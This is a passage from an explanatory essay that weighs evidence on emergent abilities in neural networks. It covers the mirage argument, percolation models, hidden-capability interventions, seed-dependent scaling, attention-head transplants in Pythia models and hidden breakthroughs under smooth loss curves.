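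Farid and colleagues compared several families of image generators using only ordinary prompts. Models that predict continuous values learned to combine concepts in new ways, while MaskGIT, which chooses from a fixed set of image codes, struggled. How suddenly the models improved depended on the tokenizer, which compresses images before the generator processes them. Progress was gradual with a continuous tokenizer and more abrupt with a discrete one, although the final results were similar.

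### Revealing an ability or supplying it

An intervention may give the network something it lacked. The steering vectors of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues may have done this, because the researchers fitted them to images of what the network was supposed to draw. In the synthetic experiments, a vector added to the prompt's representation had 5,120 adjustable numbers, enough to store information about what a square in front looks like.

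*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) shows that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can perform some tasks even when their internal layers are untrained. Zhong and Andreas left those layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, which translate tokens into the network's internal representations and back. Networks with a width of 1,024 reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers. With a width of 16, accuracy on addition was only 27%.

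Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random networks could already perform these tasks and needed only the right encoding. But the trained embeddings may also have supplied an important part of the ability. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) shows theoretically that a suitable prompt can make even a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values at nearby points. Finding an input that produces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it in training.

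This objection applies most directly to another experiment by Park and colleagues. They took the module that converts prompts into internal representations from the last checkpoint of a run and transplanted it into earlier ones. In some runs, ordinary prompts then worked from about 6,000 steps. They suggest that the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles but needed a better representation of the prompt. But the transplanted module had received thousands of additional training steps and may have supplied part of the ability itself. In other runs, the transplant did not help.

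Exaggerated prompts and latent interventions are much harder to dismiss in this way. The researchers chose among 5 strengths of blue and 16 combinations of α and β, so their choice could supply at most four bits of information, and the same settings failed before the turn. Something in the network must have changed at around 6,000 steps for these simple methods to start working.

It is less clear that the ability was complete by then. As in the linear theory, a strong push could amplify a partial response until the image counts as correct. The agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods are not independent. Park and colleagues derived the "blue" direction for the latent intervention from (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), the same extreme blue they used in their strongest exaggerated prompt.

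## Do these models refute the mirage argument?

The percolation and hidden-capability experiments show that a network can change suddenly in ways that the choice of metric does not explain, but they do not show that this happened in the language models whose jumps in performance started the debate. In an appendix to the percolation paper, Lubana and colleagues call the mirage argument credible but "certainly not the complete story" and raise three objections.

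### Sudden drops in the loss itself

Lubana and colleagues first object that jumps also occur in continuous metrics. The mirage argument assumes that the loss falls smoothly and explains how a harsh metric can make that improvement look sudden. If the loss itself drops suddenly, there is no smooth improvement for the metric to distort. They point to the drop at around 1,000 steps in their own experiment and to similar results elsewhere. Angelica Chen and colleagues saw a sudden drop in loss while training BERT, an early language model from Google. Pulkit Gopalani, Lubana and Wei Hu saw an abrupt improvement, measured by mean squared error, in networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix.

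This is a good objection to the claim that metrics cause every jump. The preprint of the mirage paper, which Lubana and colleagues cite, came close to making that claim, but the published version does not. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include all three from the mirage paper, also makes a weaker claim, that some emergent phenomena can be a mirage. It acknowledges a finding by Du and colleagues that many tasks keep their jumps under continuous metrics.

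The objection is weaker for percolation, because the percolation model does not describe the large drop in loss. At the transition it does describe, the loss on the two narrower tasks falls only slightly, so a sceptic could accept the whole model and still call the improvement gradual.

### Does each token improve smoothly?

Lubana and colleagues also object that the mirage calculation applies the scaling law for the average loss to each token of an answer, although the loss on individual tokens can change very differently. In their experiment, the loss on single tasks did not follow a power law. They add that Schaeffer and colleagues' own 2024 paper showed discontinuous progress on individual tokens.

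That paper's main results point the other way. Schaeffer and colleagues asked why scores on multiple-choice tests are so hard to forecast when average loss is easy to forecast. Across five model families and 12 tests, they measured how closely a model's score on each question followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. These are rank correlations, which are perfect for any curve that always rises, even if nearly all of the rise comes at once, so they neither confirm nor rule out sudden progress on single tokens.

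Schaeffer and colleagues found a different problem for the mirage argument. The log-probability of the correct answer correlated closely with computation, but the correlation weakened as they converted the log-probability into a grade. After they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options, only about 40% of the ARC questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

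Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts nearly all of the 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. In the experiments, models that gave the correct option the same probability differed by many orders of magnitude in the probability they gave the wrong ones. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out these differences.

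The Brier score did not restore the relationship, because it also depends on the wrong options. Yet in the mirage paper, switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear. A metric can therefore remove a jump without making performance easy to predict. Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities partly as ones that extrapolation fails to predict, so explaining why a curve looks sharp does not show whether it could have been predicted.

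### What a useful metric has to measure

Lubana and colleagues' last objection is that a continuous metric is useful only if it tracks progress on the task. Suppose a model has to add 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so both have an edit distance of 1 from the correct answer, 21. But 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. (The formula printed in the appendix gives 0.5 for each answer instead of 1, but they still tie.)

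The example shows that edit distance is a crude measure of arithmetic. Exact match is even cruder, since it gives both answers zero. To show that edit distance had hidden a real jump, someone would have to rescore the same outputs with a metric that accounts for place value, such as numerical error, and find a jump. Lubana and colleagues did not do this. The objection also doesn't apply to one of the mirage paper's original tests, which kept exact match and only increased the number of questions.

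Lubana and colleagues tried a metric that gives partial credit on their unscrambling task, the share of words in the right position. On this metric, the improvement that came with learning the grammar is easy to see, but the later one, which came with learning the type constraints, is visible only when they enlarge the plot. They suggest that a metric that ignores a task's structure can make a real jump look marginal. A defender of the mirage argument could reply that the jump mostly disappeared once the network got partial credit.

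Lubana and colleagues treat this metric as equivalent to edit distance, but it can be much harsher. If the network moves the last word of a sentence to the front and leaves the rest in order, almost every word is in the wrong position, but two edits would repair it.

### What the toy experiments leave open

The mirage paper is about finished models of different sizes, whereas the toy experiments follow single networks through training. Each point on a graph of performance against model size comes from a separate training run with its own random starting weights, but all the points on a curve of performance against training time can come from the same network.

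A sudden change during training could plausibly appear as a jump between model sizes. If larger networks reach the change after fewer steps, and researchers stop every network at the same step, the smaller ones will stop before the change and the larger ones after it. Researchers also often combine model size and training time into a single measure of computation, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. But experiments on a toy network cannot show whether this happened with GPT-3 or PaLM.

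The new definition of emergence also excludes, by definition, jumps that come from scoring alone. Lubana and colleagues count a jump as emergent only if the network learns a general pattern in the data at the same moment. The definition is reasonable, but adopting it does not establish how many of the published jumps qualify. Lubana and colleagues leave that count to future work and suggest starting with Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints.

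Their artificial language also makes sharp transitions more likely. It has one grammar and ten equally large classes of words, so learning a single rule helps with many sentences. Ordinary text contains far more patterns, some common and some rare. A network might learn each one suddenly but at a different time, so its average performance would still improve smoothly.

### When chance decides whether a model learns

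Experiments that repeat the same training run many times suggest another explanation for published jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training at each model size with hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

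To check whether exact match had created the two groups, the researchers replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over the test problems. This measure has no cutoff, but the runs still formed two groups.

When researchers train only one model of each size, a gradual change in the odds of success can look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. With one run per size, there is a 54% chance that the results will switch once from failure to success and stay there. The ability would then seem to require a particular size, even though the switch could easily have happened at another. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped as the networks grew and another whose scores climbed steadily.

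Some of the changes were abrupt even across hundreds of runs. Single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and a group of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs didn't succeed until the networks were much larger, so the point where a published curve jumps may be a poor guide to the smallest model that can learn the task.

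Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers. They made 80 such copies and trained each further on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The copies at 10% also split into two groups by loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were a single group (*p* < 0.001).

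The copies that scored near zero had mostly failed to learn the answer format, so the split is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Each copy also began with most of a trained model intact, and a model trained from scratch might behave differently. Still, the experiments count against both simple accounts of emergence. The difference between a successful and a failed run is real, but there is often no single model size at which the ability appears.

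### Jumps inside real language models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size. In one task, the prompt listed the numbers 1 to 9, then repeated them up to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose steeply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so a scoring cutoff cannot explain the rise. However, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the change could still have been gradual between them.

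The jump came at different times in different runs. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters eventually solved the task, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. With this pattern, a sudden jump in performance during training would also appear as a jump when comparing models of different sizes.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. A transformer divides its attention among many heads, each with its own pattern. The researchers recorded each head's pattern in the later checkpoint and forced the same head in the earlier checkpoint to use it. Transplanting the patterns of the 16 heads that had helped most gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's ability. Two of the heads had simple roles. One attended to the previous token, and the other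 found the token to copy. The researchers found similar jumps in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

The transplant shows that the rest of the earlier checkpoint's network could already use the transplanted patterns, and that attention was the main thing missing. It does not reveal a hidden capability in Park and colleagues' sense, because the checkpoint had not yet learned those patterns.

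Each test used a single prompt, which makes learning look more sudden. Different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Using a single prompt is also a poor match for Lubana and colleagues' requirement that several tasks improve together. In the 410-million-parameter models, different prompts relied on some of the same heads, and on average the shared heads made up 23% of all the heads involved, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

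*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which Olsson and colleagues intervened in training itself. They studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. These heads normally need two layers, and they form during a short stretch of training in which the model gets much better at using its context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is better evidence of causation than a transplant into a saved checkpoint, because the researchers changed whether and when the mechanism formed.

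### Sudden changes under a smooth curve

If language models learn many things suddenly, their smooth loss curves need an explanation. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the average conceals the individual changes. They divided the loss in two ways. They followed each token separately, and they also calculated how much of each change in its loss came from the network's movement in a particular direction. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to the parameters. To a first approximation, the contribution of direction *b* between two checkpoints is

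(slope of the loss along *b*) × (distance the parameters moved along *b*)

The researchers added a correction for curvature and then grouped tokens whose curves changed at similar times. They tried this on a 9-million-parameter network learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but no group was more than about half carries. When they grouped by direction, one group was 97% carries. In a 40-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia, they found groups with recognisable grammatical roles, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

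These results support the idea that a smooth average can hide structure, but they are weaker evidence about sudden abilities. In many of the groups, the contribution of one direction changed sharply while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth, so someone watching what the network could do would have seen no jump. Kangaslahti and colleagues also report that about 36% of their groups had hidden breakthroughs, but they date a breakthrough by the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the count shows when changes happened, not how sharp they were. The mirage argument's point that a metric can create a jump applies to this method too.

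### Does any of this test percolation?

All three studies give some support to the general thesis that jumps can reflect real changes in a network. Baherwani and colleagues give the strongest support, because they connect a jump in a continuous metric to a specific internal change in ordinary language models. None of the three studies tests percolation, because the researchers did not count links between entities and properties in the training data or check whether the timing of a jump followed the square-root rule.

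Baherwani and colleagues' work on artificial tasks suggests that learning can also be delayed because a network's attention has not yet settled on the relevant inputs. In one task, a transformer had to predict how a row of cells would change, which required it to find the few relevant cells in a long sequence. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers guided its attention towards the right cells, it began learning almost immediately from the same kind of data. In the percolation model, the delay occurs because the data have not yet connected enough pairs, and better attention would not supply the missing connections. Evidence for one cause is therefore not evidence for the other, although both could operate in the same network.

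### Is a jump enough for emergence?

Some researchers think the debate has focused on the wrong property. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) draw on the study of complex systems, where emergence means that a simpler description of a system becomes possible. In fluid dynamics, their example, an engineer can use a few bulk quantities to predict how water flows without following each molecule, and this doesn't require any abrupt change.

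On this view, a jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last missing piece, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call the resulting jump emergent. They would want evidence that a neural network had formed new, simpler internal variables that explain its behaviour without reference to every weight. They are especially cautious about trained systems, because training adjusts each component individually and so may simply program in the behaviour.

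The percolation model proposes a variable of this kind, the size of the largest cluster. But nobody has measured it inside a network, so the model does not yet meet their standard. The attention patterns in Pythia can at least be measured, and they affect the output, but it is less clear that they provide a simpler description of the whole network.

In their survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez and colleagues treat sudden transitions as a real obstacle to forecasting individual abilities, because these transitions break the kind of extrapolation that works for the overall loss. The survey's coauthors include Naomi Saphra, who also worked on the studies by Zhao and Kangaslahti, and Stella Biderman, who also worked on the 2024 paper by Schaeffer.

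The survey also reports that Van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, with some large exceptions. This suggests that chance matters less than the results on single prompts imply. It also reports that Snell and colleagues found that further training on a task shifts the point at which the ability emerges towards weaker models. They could use the size of this shift to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Researchers found most other warning signs by searching earlier checkpoints when they already knew when the jump had happened.
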